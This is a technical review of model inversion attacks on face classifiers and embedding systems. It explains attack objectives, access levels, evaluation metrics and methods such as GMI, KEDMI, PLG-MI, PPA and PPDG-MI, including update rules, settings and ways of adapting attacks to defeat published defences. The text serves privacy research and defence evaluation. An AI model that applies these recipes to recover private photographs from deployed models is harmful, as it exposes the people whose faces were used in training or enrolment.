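# Limits of model inversion attacks: auxiliary data, model access and data other than images

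## What model inversion is and what the attacker is assumed to have

A model inversion attack uses a trained machine-learning model to reconstruct private data, which may be training data or an input the model has processed. In the standard example, a company trains a face-recognition classifier on photographs of its staff, so that it takes in a photograph and returns a name. The attacker starts with a name and searches for a picture that the classifier would match to it. If the search succeeds, they get a likeness of someone whose photographs the company never released.

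Work on these attacks began in 2014 with a study that inferred patients' genetic markers from a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs*, a survey by Fang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), traces the attacks from that study to decision trees and small face-recognition networks, then to deep networks that process colour photographs, and later to text and graphs. The version of the survey that runs to April 2026 covers more than 130 papers.

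### What the attack recovers

*Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines the attack formally. The attacker has a target model f and some prior knowledge K, and looks for a reverse mapping that takes f and K and returns an approximation of the private data. A good attack makes the distance between the approximation and the private data small. Only the researchers evaluating the attack can measure that distance, because the attacker never sees the private data.

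Fang and colleagues' definition allows K to be empty. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a limiting case, since even the pioneering attacks started with some information, such as a few known facts about a patient, the name of a target person or a stock of public data. A reconstruction therefore depends on both the model and what the attacker already had, and one cannot tell from a convincing picture how much each contributed.

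Attacks also differ in what they recover, and the word "reconstruction" covers three different results. The first is a hidden attribute, where the attacker has most of a person's record, say age, weight and prescribed dose, and infers the missing field. The second is a class representative, a picture or text that shows what a class generally looks like but matches no particular training example. The harm depends on the class. A representative is a portrait if the class is a single person, but for a class like "chest X-rays with pneumonia" it shows a typical diseased lung and exposes no patient. The third and most damaging result is a particular example, either an actual photograph from the training set or the exact sentence that a user submitted.

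Attacks usually recover attributes, representatives or a subset of the training data. Zhou and colleagues use the term full-set reconstruction only for the rare case where the output covers every sample. In *SoK*, which sets out common definitions and a benchmark for the field, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran ten attacks on image classifiers, and none reconstructed its target data exactly.

### How it differs from other privacy attacks

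Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already holds was in the training set. Gradient inversion reconstructs inputs from gradients, the numerical updates that participants exchange when they train a model jointly. Training-data extraction samples a generative model until it outputs text or images it memorised.

Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem. In principle, an attacker with a perfect membership test could reconstruct the training images by running the test on every possible image. But there are too many possible images to check, and no existing test is perfect.

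Surveys differ on which attacks count as model inversion. Wen and colleagues include an attack on gradients among the ten attacks they cover. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group inversion, membership inference and training-data extraction as attacks that lead from a model to its data. They keep model extraction separate because it copies the model itself, although someone who has copied a model can then invert the copy. Zhou and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker observes. They count recovering a user's hidden prompt from a language model's output as inversion, because the attacker works back from an observed signal to the input that produced it, but they exclude getting the same model to output memorised strings.

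### Why the attacker needs a prior

Write x for the private input and y for the model's output. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate x once the attacker knows y:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The attacker gets p(y | x) from the target model by feeding in a candidate x and reading off how strongly the model associates it with y. The other factor, p(x), is the prior, meaning how probable the candidate was before the attacker queried the model. It comes from auxiliary data or from general assumptions, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

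Suppose the hidden attribute is a gene variant that 30% of patients carry, and that the observed dose is three times as probable for carriers as for non-carriers. The odds that this patient is a carrier rise from 30 to 70 to 90 to 70, which raises the probability from 30% to about 56%. From the population figure alone, which is the imputation baseline here, the attacker would have guessed "non-carrier". The model's contribution is the increase from 30% to about 56%, so reporting only the 56% would overstate it.

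An attribute with a handful of values lets the attacker try them all. Nobody can list all images, so the attacker has to search, and Zhou and colleagues write the search as a minimisation over candidate images x̂:

minimise L(f(x̂), y) + λR(x̂)

This is Bayes' rule again, with logarithms taken and the sign flipped. L is small when the model's output for the candidate agrees with y, R is small when the candidate looks like a natural image, and λ sets the balance between them. A simple choice of R penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

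If R is weak or missing, an attacker who adjusts pixels freely will usually land on an image that has no meaning to a human viewer, because deep classifiers give high scores to enormous numbers of such images. Most recent attacks on images therefore use a generative prior. This is a generator, trained on public photographs, that turns a latent code (a short vector of numbers) into an image. The attacker adjusts the code instead of the pixels, so every candidate looks more or less like a face. Zhou and colleagues point out that the method depends on how well the generator's images match the private ones. Another problem is that a good face generator produces a plausible face whether or not the target model has contributed anything.

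Counting bits gives a rough idea of how much information the prior has to supply. Picking out one person among 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 values, and at 256 levels per value that is 98,304 bits. An image of a real face can be described in far fewer bits, because faces share a layout and adjacent pixels are similar, but it still takes many more than 10. The label "person 417" alone therefore cannot determine the shape of the jaw, the lighting and the background.

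This bound covers only what the label specifies, not what the model's parameters or repeated queries reveal. An attacker with the parameters has millions of numbers that training adjusted to fit the private photographs. Even an attacker who sees only labels can receive up to 10 bits per answer, so 10,000 queries could in theory return nearly 100,000 bits, slightly more than the raw image contains. The actual amount is much lower because the attacker can predict most of the answers in advance, and much of what they do learn is about the model's decision boundaries rather than anyone's face.

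### Levels of access to the model

The attacker's view of the target model ranges from everything to a single word per query.

| Access | What the attacker has | Everyday deployment |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Architecture and parameters, and so gradients | A developer posts a model's weights for download, or a phone app ships with the whole model inside it |
| Grey-box | Something in between, such as intermediate features, explanations, or the architecture without the parameters | A phone runs the first few layers and sends the resulting features to a server, which finishes the prediction |
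| Score-only | Confidence scores for each query | A cloud service for image recognition returns a list of categories with a probability for each |
| Label-only | The predicted class for each query | A camera at an office door displays the name of the person it recognises and nothing else |

White-box access is valuable because it gives the attacker gradients. A gradient shows, for every pixel or every number in a latent code, which direction of change raises the target's score, so each step of the search improves the whole candidate at once. An attacker who sees only scores has to submit candidates, compare their scores and keep the better ones. If the model returns only labels, the attacker can't compare candidates in the same class this way, because they all get the same label, and has to probe for the points where the label changes.

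Attackers with restricted access can also use their queries to train a surrogate model, an imitation of the target whose gradients they can compute. Whichever method they use, a service that charges for queries or limits how many a customer may send per day can make an attack impractical even though it works in a laboratory.

Grey-box is the most loosely defined of these categories. Zhou and colleagues count exposed features, like scores and labels, as a kind of restricted interface, but treat attacks that use explanations as a separate threat model. An explanation might be a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced a prediction. Wen and colleagues describe another mixed case, in which outsiders can only query the encoder but can inspect the layers after it. They argue that results for black-box and white-box access bound the results for everything in between.

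That argument is sound for attacks on training data, because anyone with the whole model can compute whatever a partial view would have shown them, but it does not apply to attacks on inputs the model has processed. A server that receives the features of a user's photograph has information about that photograph that someone who only downloads the complete model does not have.

### Levels of auxiliary data

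Wen and colleagues use three levels for the attacker's data: none, data from a similar distribution, and data from the same distribution. They separate "similar" from "same" by how specific the attacker's knowledge is. An attacker who knows that the private images are faces and collects other faces from the internet has data from a similar distribution. In their example of the same distribution, the attacker has other images of the people in the training set. The difference between the two distributions is called distribution shift, and it may come from population, pose, camera or cropping.

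The labels do not show all the help an attacker has. An attacker who downloads a pretrained face generator may never handle a photograph, but the generator's makers trained it on many, so Zhou and colleagues list a pretrained generator as an auxiliary resource. Partial knowledge of the target record also helps. A blurred copy of the photograph, or all but one field of a medical file, narrows the search far more than general knowledge of faces or patients.

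An attacker whose auxiliary data is listed as "None" can still have useful statistics. DeepInversion, one of the attacks in the benchmark, uses no outside images. It relies on the averages and variances that many networks store in their normalisation layers, which summarise the network's internal activations on the training data. These statistics come from the target model, so white-box access partly replaces auxiliary data.

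The ten attacks that Wen and colleagues selected show how often researchers assume the attacker has white-box access or auxiliary data. Eight of them target a model with a fixed training set. Seven of those eight need white-box access, and the other works through queries but needs auxiliary data from the same or a similar distribution.

Whether European Union privacy law applies to a model depends partly on what an attacker is assumed to have. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting those data out of it is insignificant, given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". Those means depend on what further information an attacker could obtain, at what cost, and on whether the model is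 public or open only to employees. The Board's follow-up, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), was open for comment as a draft until 30 October 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Anonymous or not?* (2026), the draft confirms that the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another who has the means to re-identify people.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

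Attack accuracy is the most common measure for images. Researchers train a separate evaluation classifier on the private data, run it on the reconstructions, and count the share that it assigns to the intended class. If the attacker targets 100 people and the classifier correctly identifies 80 of them, attack accuracy is 80%. Critics of the measure include Wen and colleagues, who produced images resembling random noise that an evaluation classifier accepted with confidence above 0.9.

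Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two whole sets of images. A standard network called Inception turns every image into a vector of features. Researchers then summarise the private set and the reconstructed set by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors, and compute

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower is better, and zero means that the two summaries coincide. FID captures whether the reconstructions look, as a group, like the private images. It does not check whether any one of them shows the right person.

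To compute nearest-neighbour distance, researchers find the private example closest to each reconstruction and average the distances. They can measure distance between pixels or between a network's features, and results are comparable only if they were measured the same way. Wen and colleagues add coverage, the share of private examples that are the closest match for at least one reconstruction. An attack that produces the same accurate portrait a thousand times has a small average distance but almost no coverage.

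These measures can disagree. In the benchmark, Wen and colleagues attacked a classifier trained on 20,000 photographs of celebrities. Revealer, an attack that uses a generative prior, had a better FID than DeepDream, which adjusts pixels under simple smoothness rules (93 against 370). Revealer's images also looked better. But DeepDream's images were closer to their nearest private photographs by mean squared error between pixels (0.041 against 0.088), probably because a smooth, blurred image is at a moderate distance from many photographs without resembling any of them. Coverage, like visual inspection, favored Revealer, at 32% against 8%. Revealer's coverage was higher, at 61%, when the training set held 2,000 photographs. Wen and colleagues interpreted such declines as a sign that attacks pick up general features of the training data more than individual samples.

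Text needs a different measure, and many papers use BLEU, which comes from machine translation. For runs of one, two, three and four words, BLEU computes the share of runs in the reconstruction that also occur in the original. The score is the geometric mean of those four shares, with a penalty if the reconstruction is too short, and papers report it on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. The score depends on exact wording and order. "The man bit the dog" contains all five words of "the dog bit the man" and three of its four word pairs, but no run of three words in common, so its basic BLEU score is zero. A faithful paraphrase can score just as low, even when it reveals everything the writer wanted to keep private.

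## Recovering faces with full model access and public photographs

An attacker is best placed when they can read a face classifier's parameters and have a large public collection of photographs of other people. The attacker wants to recover a recognisable picture of each person in the classifier's private training photographs. In the standard experiments, the public and private photographs come from the same collection, are cropped the same way, and differ only in who appears in them.

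### Adjusting pixels directly

*Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an attack that uses no public photographs. The attacker picks a name, computes how changing each of about 10,000 greyscale pixels would affect the classifier's confidence in that name, shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeats. Many reconstructions took 1.4 seconds, and those from more complex models took 10 to 20 minutes. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then tried to pick the person out of a line-up using only the reconstruction. For the simplest of three target models, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, and the most skilled workers came close to 95%. They did worse with the other two models but still far better than guessing.

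The simplest model was a softmax classifier, which has one weight per pixel for each name. Its gradient for a name is therefore a crude portrait, showing where that person's photographs are brighter or darker than other people's. Deep networks contain no such portrait. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran the pixel attack on three deep face classifiers in *The Secret Revealer*. Attack accuracy was 0% on all three, although the target models assigned every one of the meaningless images to the intended person.

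An attacker has to change hundreds of pixels together to alter the shape of a nose. A deep network's score also responds to small, uncoordinated changes all over the image, and far more of those are possible. Gradient descent makes whichever changes raise the score fastest, so it soon produces an image that scores highly but looks like noise. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples when someone builds them to fool a model.

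### Searching a generator's latent codes

Zhang and colleagues' own attack, generative model inversion (GMI), restricts its search to images that look like faces. They tested it on CelebA, 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities, which they cropped and shrank to 64 × 64 pixels. The target's private set contained 30,000 photographs of 1,000 people. The attacker's public photographs came from the remaining celebrities, so nobody appeared in both sets.

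The attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the public photographs, training a generator against a discriminator that scores how real an image looks. GMI adds a diversity term, which rewards the generator when different input codes produce images with different internal features in the target model. Without this term, the generator might produce faces whose features are all similar, which would leave the search with no signal to follow. The attacker uses the public photographs only at this stage. This stage also requires the target's gradients, because the attacker has to pass the diversity term back through the target's feature layers.

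The attacker then fixes both networks and looks for the latent code z that solves

minimise over z: −D(G(z)) − λ log C(G(z)), with λ = 100

where C(G(z)) is the probability that the target gives to the intended person. The first term is the realism loss and the second is the identity loss. This is the objective from Bayes' rule again, except that the weight λ now multiplies the identity term.

One update goes as follows. Suppose the current code produces a stranger's face, and the target puts the probability that it shows person 417 at 0.01. The weighted identity loss is −100 × ln 0.01, or about 461. Backpropagation through the target gives a gradient over the image's 12,288 colour values. The attacker carries it on through the generator with the chain rule:

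∇_z L = Jᵀ ∇_x L

Each column of the matrix J records how the image changes when one number in the code changes. If raising the seventh number widens the jaw, the seventh entry of ∇_z L measures how much a wider jaw would raise or lower the loss. The discriminator supplies a gradient for realism in the same way. With momentum, the update is

v ← 0.9v + ∇_z L, then z ← z − 0.02v

The new code gives a slightly different face. If the probability for person 417 rises to 0.05, the weighted identity loss falls to about 300. The total loss then falls too, unless the realism score drops by more than 161. GMI takes 1,500 such steps from each of five random starting codes and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

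GMI's accuracy was 28%, 44% and 46% on the three deep classifiers where the pixel attack had failed. Zhang and colleagues also ran an imputation baseline, a GAN that produced faces from the public photographs alone, and it scored 0%. The public photographs therefore made the faces realistic, while the information about identity came from the target classifier. When the attacker already had a photograph of the person with the centre of the face masked, that photograph also supplied some of the identity information. The baseline then reached 34%, and GMI reached between 78% and 82%.

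Zhang and colleagues proved that, if the attacker has a good estimate of the prior, a model that predicts better from the sensitive features also gives the attacker a better estimate of those features. In their experiments, differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record, did little to stop GMI on handwritten digits, and they could not train a useful face classifier with it. Differential privacy protects single records, but GMI recovers what the examples of a class have in common, and each private person in CelebA had about 30 photographs.

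### Fitting the generator to the target

GMI's generator learns about faces in general and very little about the people the attacker is after. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen, Kahla and colleagues, 2020) concluded that accuracy of around 45% reflected a poor attack, not that deep networks remember little about their training data. In its method, KEDMI, the attacker runs every public photograph through the target and records the probabilities it assigns to the private people. The discriminator learns to predict these probabilities as well as separate real images from generated ones, which pushes the generator to keep the features that the target uses. Another loss term favours images that the target classifies confidently. The public photographs therefore provide information from the target before the search begins, although collecting the probabilities requires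 only queries, not gradients.

An experiment with digits illustrates the difference. The target model was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the attacker had only images of 5 to 9. When GMI tried to reconstruct a 0, the image tended to look like a 6. The target had no class for 6, so it classified these images as zeros. An evaluation classifier trained on all ten digits assigned the intended label to only 8% of GMI's images, compared with 68% of KEDMI's.

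KEDMI also searches for a distribution of codes for each person, rather than a single code as GMI does. The attacker adjusts the distribution's mean and spread by gradient descent. In Chen and colleagues' tests against VGG16, one of the three face classifiers, GMI scored 21%. Changing only the GAN training raised this to 43%, using only the distribution raised it to 47%, and doing both raised it to 72%. An attacker with all three classifiers, which were trained on the same private photographs, scored 95%.

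*Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack, PLG-MI, that sorts the public photographs more drastically. For each private person, it selects the public photographs that the target scores highest for that person. If the person is a young white man with blond hair, most of the selected photographs show blond white people. The attacker labels them with the private person's number and trains a conditional GAN, whose generator takes that number as a second input. Part of the generator's loss depends on whether the target assigns each generated face to the right person, so gradients from the target reach the generator throughout training. The later search covers only codes for faces that already resemble the victim. Attack accuracy on the three CelebA classifiers was between 97% and 100%. DiffusionMI,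 described by Fang and colleagues, uses pseudo-labels in the same way to train a diffusion model instead of a GAN.

### One downloaded generator for many targets

Training a new GAN for every target is slow. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a downloaded copy of StyleGAN2, a high-resolution generator already trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs from Flickr. The paper's attack, PPA, can use the same generator against any face classifier, and it makes 200 images in about five minutes on one graphics processor. It needs no auxiliary data beyond the photographs used to train the generator. Those photographs differ from the private ones in cropping and background, so PPA drops the discriminator, which would make the results look more like FFHQ images.

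PPA samples 2,000 codes for each person, keeps the 200 that the target scores highest, and improves those by gradient descent. At each step it randomly crops the generated image before passing it to the target, which makes it harder for the search to exploit a pattern that works only at one exact position. Still, nearly all the final images score close to 1, including faces with the wrong features. PPA therefore crops each final image in 100 random ways and keeps the 50 images with the highest average scores. On FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 actors and actresses, this final selection raised attack accuracy from 80% to 94%. It needs no private data, so a real attacker could do the same.

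The finished pictures are 1,024 pixels wide, much larger than the private photographs. In PPA's standard settings, described in *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023), the attacker crops each picture to its central 800 × 800 pixels and shrinks the crop to 224 × 224 for the target. About 39% of the picture lies outside the crop and doesn't affect the score. The generator supplies whatever appears there, such as the background, as well as any detail too fine to remain after shrinking.

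### Losses that keep the search moving

GMI's identity loss is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Its gradient with respect to the target model's logit (raw score) for the intended person is p − 1, where p is the probability the model assigns to that person. At p = 0.99 the gradient is only −0.01, so the search nearly stops, often while the face still has the wrong features.

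PPA replaces it with a distance from hyperbolic geometry, the Poincaré distance:

d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u holds the target's logits, scaled so that their absolute values add up to 1, and v is a vector with 0.9999 for the intended person and 0 for everyone else. The denominator is close to zero when u is close to v, which keeps the gradient large. When cross-entropy replaced this loss, PPA's accuracy on FaceScrub fell from 94% to 76%. Yuan and colleagues use a max-margin loss, which is the highest logit among the other people minus the intended person's logit. Its gradient does not shrink.

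Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, object to cross-entropy for another reason. The probability for person 417 can go up because the face looks more like 417, or because it looks less like everyone else. Only the first helps the attacker. They maximise the intended person's logit alone:

minimise −p·w + λ‖p − p_reg‖²

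Here p is the vector of features in the target model's second-to-last layer (no longer a probability), and w is the vector of final-layer weights for the intended person. The second term pulls p towards a reference value, p_reg, which stops the search from simply making p longer. The attacker estimates p_reg by running public photographs through the target model.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that 26.7% of 1,500 KEDMI reconstructions scored well on the target model but poorly on a second classifier trained on the same private photographs. An attacker has no such second classifier, but can train several smaller networks to copy the target's outputs on public photographs, then search for a face that scores well on both the target and the copies. This step, called model augmentation, is combined with logit maximisation in LOMMA, which can be added to other attacks.

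The table gives attack accuracy on a ResNet-152 classifier trained on CelebA, according to who ran the test.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 44% | 32% | 31% | 31% |
| KEDMI | – | 81% | 81% | 74% |
| GMI with LOMMA | – | – | 82% | – |
| KEDMI with LOMMA | – | – | 93% | – |
| PLG-MI | – | – | – | 100% |

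GMI's score depends on how it is tested. Zhang and colleagues kept the best of five attempts by identity loss, while Chen and colleagues averaged all five, which probably explains part of the gap between their results. The increase from 31% to 82% is more informative because Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator and target. Most of the increase came from the new loss, which reached 79% without the copied networks. GMI's early scores had greatly understated how much an attacker could recover from the classifier.

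### Why searching through a generator works

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, give a geometric account of what the generator contributes. They plotted the gradient over the pixels during attacks and found that it looked like noise, even when the attack was succeeding. The images that a generator can produce form a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. After a small step of size η in the code, the image changes by approximately

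−η J Jᵀ ∇_x L

This change always lies along the surface. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any part of the pixel gradient perpendicular to the surface, so the generator filters out the uncoordinated changes that ruin the pixel attack.

Peng and colleagues use an alignment score, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the surface, to measure how much of the gradient lies along the surface. A random direction scores about √(k/d) for a code of k numbers and an image of d numbers. With a code of 100 numbers and a 64 × 64 colour image, that is 0.09. The gradients of ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher.

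If the surviving part contains the useful information, models with better-aligned gradients should be easier to invert. Peng and colleagues trained classifiers for higher alignment and found modest support for this. As the alignment score measured in training rose from 0.175 to 0.339, attack accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, even though the classifier's test accuracy fell from 97% to 94%. At an alignment score of 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 70% and test accuracy to 92%.

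Their practical method, AlignMI, had a larger effect. At every step the attacker makes 50 slightly altered copies of the current image and averages their gradients, so that the noise in them partly cancels. When the alterations were random crops, flips and small rotations, PPA's accuracy against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub rose from 82% to 94%. Adding random noise instead raised it only to 84%. Across the models they tried, AlignMI took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as plain PPA.

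### Published defences under adapted attacks

An early attack can understate what a model leaks and so make a defence look more effective than it is. BiDO, a training method that limits how closely a network's internal features depend on its input, cut GMI's accuracy against VGG16 from 19% to 5%. When Nguyen and colleagues added LOMMA to GMI, accuracy on the defended model reached 62%.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defences and several ordinary training methods in this way. They kept PPA's generator, made its learning rate ten times larger and replaced the Poincaré loss with either plain cross-entropy or cross-entropy with negative label smoothing. The smoothing sets the target probability for the intended person at about 1.05 instead of 1. The gradient is still about −0.05 when the probability reaches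 1, so the search does not stall there.

These are their results for ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub. The adapted column gives the highest accuracy among standard PPA and the two variants.

| Target model | Test accuracy | Standard PPA | Adapted PPA | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94% | 82% | 97% | 0.144 |
| NegLS | 91% | 11% | 69% | 0.216 |
| TL-DMI | 89% | 15% | 46% | 0.034 |
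| Trap-MID | 93% | 40% | 87% | 0.011 |
| Adversarial training | 89% | 43% | 63% | 0.393 |
| AT-AT | 94% | 6% | 6% | 0.021 |

NegLS trains the target with negative label smoothing, which makes the model overconfident and its gradients erratic from one step to the next. *Be Careful What You Smooth For*, which introduced the defence, tested cross-entropy and higher learning rates against it, but never both at once. Trap-MID plants a hidden trigger pattern for each person, so that the search moves towards the trigger instead of the face. TL-DMI starts with a network trained on public data and fine-tunes only its deeper layers on the private photographs.

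Accuracy rose for 25 of the 26 combinations of ResNet-152 model and dataset, but the gains were uneven. On CelebA, accuracy against NegLS rose only from 34% to 36%. The same changes helped less with IF-GMI, a newer attack that adjusts the generator's intermediate features as well as its code. A defence that looks strong on one dataset against one attack may therefore be weak on another dataset or against another attack. Even the higher figures are lower bounds on what a better attack could recover.

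The alignment scores in the table count against Peng and colleagues' hypothesis. Trap-MID had the lowest score but still leaked 87% of its identities, while NegLS scored higher than the undefended model and leaked far less under standard PPA. Smith and colleagues found that alignment explained little of the variation in leakage across 32 held-out models (a pseudo-R² of 0.085). They measured alignment along the path of the standard attack, so the gradients from a different loss might have been better aligned. The projection argument still explains why a generator helps, but alignment is a poor predictor of which models will leak.

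Adversarial robustness, which measures how often a classifier stays correct when someone makes tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it, predicted leakage better. Together with ordinary test accuracy, it predicted leakage on the same 32 models with a pseudo-R² of 0.598 under standard PPA. Smith and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on features people can see, which are also the features a face generator can draw. AT-AT fits this explanation. Its designers trained it to be easy to fool, as an experiment rather than a practical defence. It resisted every version of the attack while classifying ordinary photographs as well as the undefended model, so good predictions alone evidently do not make a model easy to invert with these attacks.

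All these figures also depend on the evaluation classifier. When Smith and colleagues rescored the same standard PPA images with an adversarially trained evaluation classifier, attack accuracy rose from 43% to 90% on the adversarially trained target and fell from 82% to 46% on the undefended model. The two evaluation classifiers were 97% and 93% accurate on real photographs.

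## Changing or removing the auxiliary images

Researchers usually test attacks on face classifiers by splitting CelebA into private and public photographs of different people, as Liu and Chen note in *Trap-MID* (2024). This split gives the attacker no picture of a victim, but it still makes the attack easier because both halves show celebrities and the same team collected, aligned and cropped all the photographs.

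Someone attacking a company's staff classifier would know that it processes faces, but probably not what camera the company used, how old its staff are or how tightly it crops their pictures. To find out how much having public and private photographs from the same source helps an attack, researchers keep the target model and white-box access fixed and change only the public photographs.

### Photographs from another collection

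Chen and colleagues attacked a VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA, using generators trained on three different public sets.

| Public photographs | GMI | KEDMI |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (other people) | 21% | 72% |
| FFHQ | 15% | 36% |
| FaceScrub | 3% | 13% |

KEDMI lost half its accuracy with FFHQ and more than four-fifths with FaceScrub, although the target had learned the same things about the private people. Chen and colleagues suggest that FaceScrub did worse because many of its photographs are small or badly lit, or show only part of a face. Another possible reason is that FaceScrub covers only a few hundred people, so it gives a generator much less variety to learn from. Chen and colleagues aligned and centre-cropped all three collections, so the losses do not include the effect of guessing the crop wrongly.

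In *Pseudo-Private Data Guided Model Inversion Attacks* (2024), Peng, Han and colleagues varied the shift gradually by mixing private CelebA photographs into FFHQ or FaceScrub in different proportions and using each mixture as the public set. Attack accuracy fell steadily as the statistical distance between the mixture and the private set grew. However, the photographs they mixed in showed the victims themselves, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a similar photographic style from the benefit of having pictures of the victims.

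PLG-MI is much less affected by a change of collection. For each victim, it selects the public photographs that the target scores highest. FFHQ is large and varied, so it probably contains faces that resemble almost any victim. Liu and Chen ran PLG-MI on VGG16 classifiers with and without defences.

| Target model | Test accuracy | PLG-MI with CelebA | PLG-MI with FFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88% | 96% | 89% |
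| MID | 77% | 93% | 66% |
| BiDO | 80% | 89% | 64% |
| NegLS | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| Trap-MID | 82% | 6% | 1% |

MID is a training method that limits how much the model's outputs reveal about its inputs. When the attacker had CelebA photographs, MID and BiDO offered almost no protection. Switching to FFHQ lowered the attacker's score by 7 points against the undefended model, but by 27 against MID and 25 against BiDO. This is probably because the defences weaken the signal from the model, so the attacker depends more on the public photographs and loses more when they fit badly. The two defended models also recognise real photographs less well, and some of the protection may come from that.

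The low figures for Trap-MID were measured against an attacker who does not know about its hidden triggers. Liu and Chen added a loss to PLG-MI that makes the features of each generated face more similar to those of the public photographs selected for that person. With CelebA, this raised attack accuracy against Trap-MID from 6% to 74%, but with FFHQ only from 1% to 22%. Giving the attacker the internal features that the triggers produce raised the FFHQ figure to 31%. A developer cannot control which photographs an attacker collects, so the CelebA results are the safer guide to how well a defence works.

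### Retraining the generator on its own reconstructions

An attacker with badly matched photographs can use the target to correct the generator. In the attacks described so far, the generator stays fixed during the search, and faces like the victim's may be rare among the images it produces. Peng and colleagues make such faces more common with a loop called PPDG-MI, which runs separately for each victim:

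1. Run an ordinary attack, such as GMI or PPA, to produce a batch of reconstructions.
2. Keep the reconstructions with the highest average score over random alterations, as in PPA's final selection.
3. Fine-tune the generator so that it produces images like these more often.
4. Attack again with the new generator, and repeat if there is time.

The attacker then restores the original generator before starting on the next person.

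Step 3 depends on the generator. If the attackers trained a small GAN themselves, they add the selected reconstructions to the public photographs and continue the training. With a downloaded StyleGAN2 they have to be more careful, because forcing its output to match a few reconstructions ruins its ability to draw faces. They first look for a latent code z whose image is close to a selected reconstruction x̂ and which the discriminator D also considers realistic:

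minimise over z: LPIPS(x̂, G(z)) − λD(G(z))

LPIPS measures the distance between two images' features in a standard network, and tracks visual similarity better than pixel differences do. The attackers then fix z and adjust the generator's weights slightly to move its output for z closer to x̂. More effective versions do this for whole batches of images at once. Without the discriminator term, attack accuracy was 13% to 22% lower.

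The following results are from one round of retraining against a VGG16 classifier trained on CelebA. "Logit loss" means LOMMA's loss, used without LOMMA's copied networks.

| Attack | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | FFHQ, before | FFHQ, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | 18% | 23% | 9% | 10% |
| GMI with logit loss | 65% | 77% | 38% | 51% |
| KEDMI | 73% | 76% | 41% | 41% |
| KEDMI with logit loss | 86% | 87% | 58% | 62% |

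For GMI with the logit loss, retraining recovered about half of what the attacker had lost by switching to FFHQ. This comparison is rough because the CelebA tests covered 100 people and the FFHQ tests 50. KEDMI gained only a third of a point with FFHQ, even though fine-tuning took 55 times as long as the attack.

PPA improved more consistently with its FFHQ generator. Its accuracy on CelebA rose from 81% to 89% against a ResNet-18 and from 65% to 73% against a ResNeSt-50. Peng and colleagues halved the number of search steps in each round, so the two-round version made the same number of queries to the target as plain PPA.

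The loop uses no new photographs, so any improvement has to come from the target's scores. Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring reconstructions worked better than fine-tuning on randomly chosen ones, which supports this. The first round also has to succeed to some extent, because if the generator cannot yet produce a face like the victim's, the attacker will train it on the wrong faces. This may be why plain GMI barely improved with FFHQ.

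### One fixed generator for face embeddings

The classifiers above can recognise only the people they were trained on, but many commercial face-recognition systems can enrol new people. When someone enrols, the system turns their photograph into an embedding, stores it, and later compares it with the embedding of a new photograph. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an attacker has stolen a stored embedding and wants to recover the face. The private data is therefore a photograph that the model has processed, usually of someone who was not in its training set.

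DiffMI uses a single diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise, called the latent code, and removes noise in many small steps to produce an image. Wang and colleagues used a generator trained on CelebA-HQ, a high-quality subset of CelebA, and did not retrain it for any target. Before the attack, they prepared a pool of 1,000 latent codes that passed a statistical test for normally distributed noise and produced a detectable face.

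For each victim, the attacker finds the three faces in the pool whose embeddings are most similar to the stolen one, measured by

S(z₁, z₂) = z₁ · z₂ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Taking the codes in order of similarity, the attacker uses gradients to adjust the noise until S reaches about 0.98 or 0.99, and stops as soon as one of them gets there. Going further would mostly fit quirks of that particular recogniser. The search takes 98 to 256 seconds per face.

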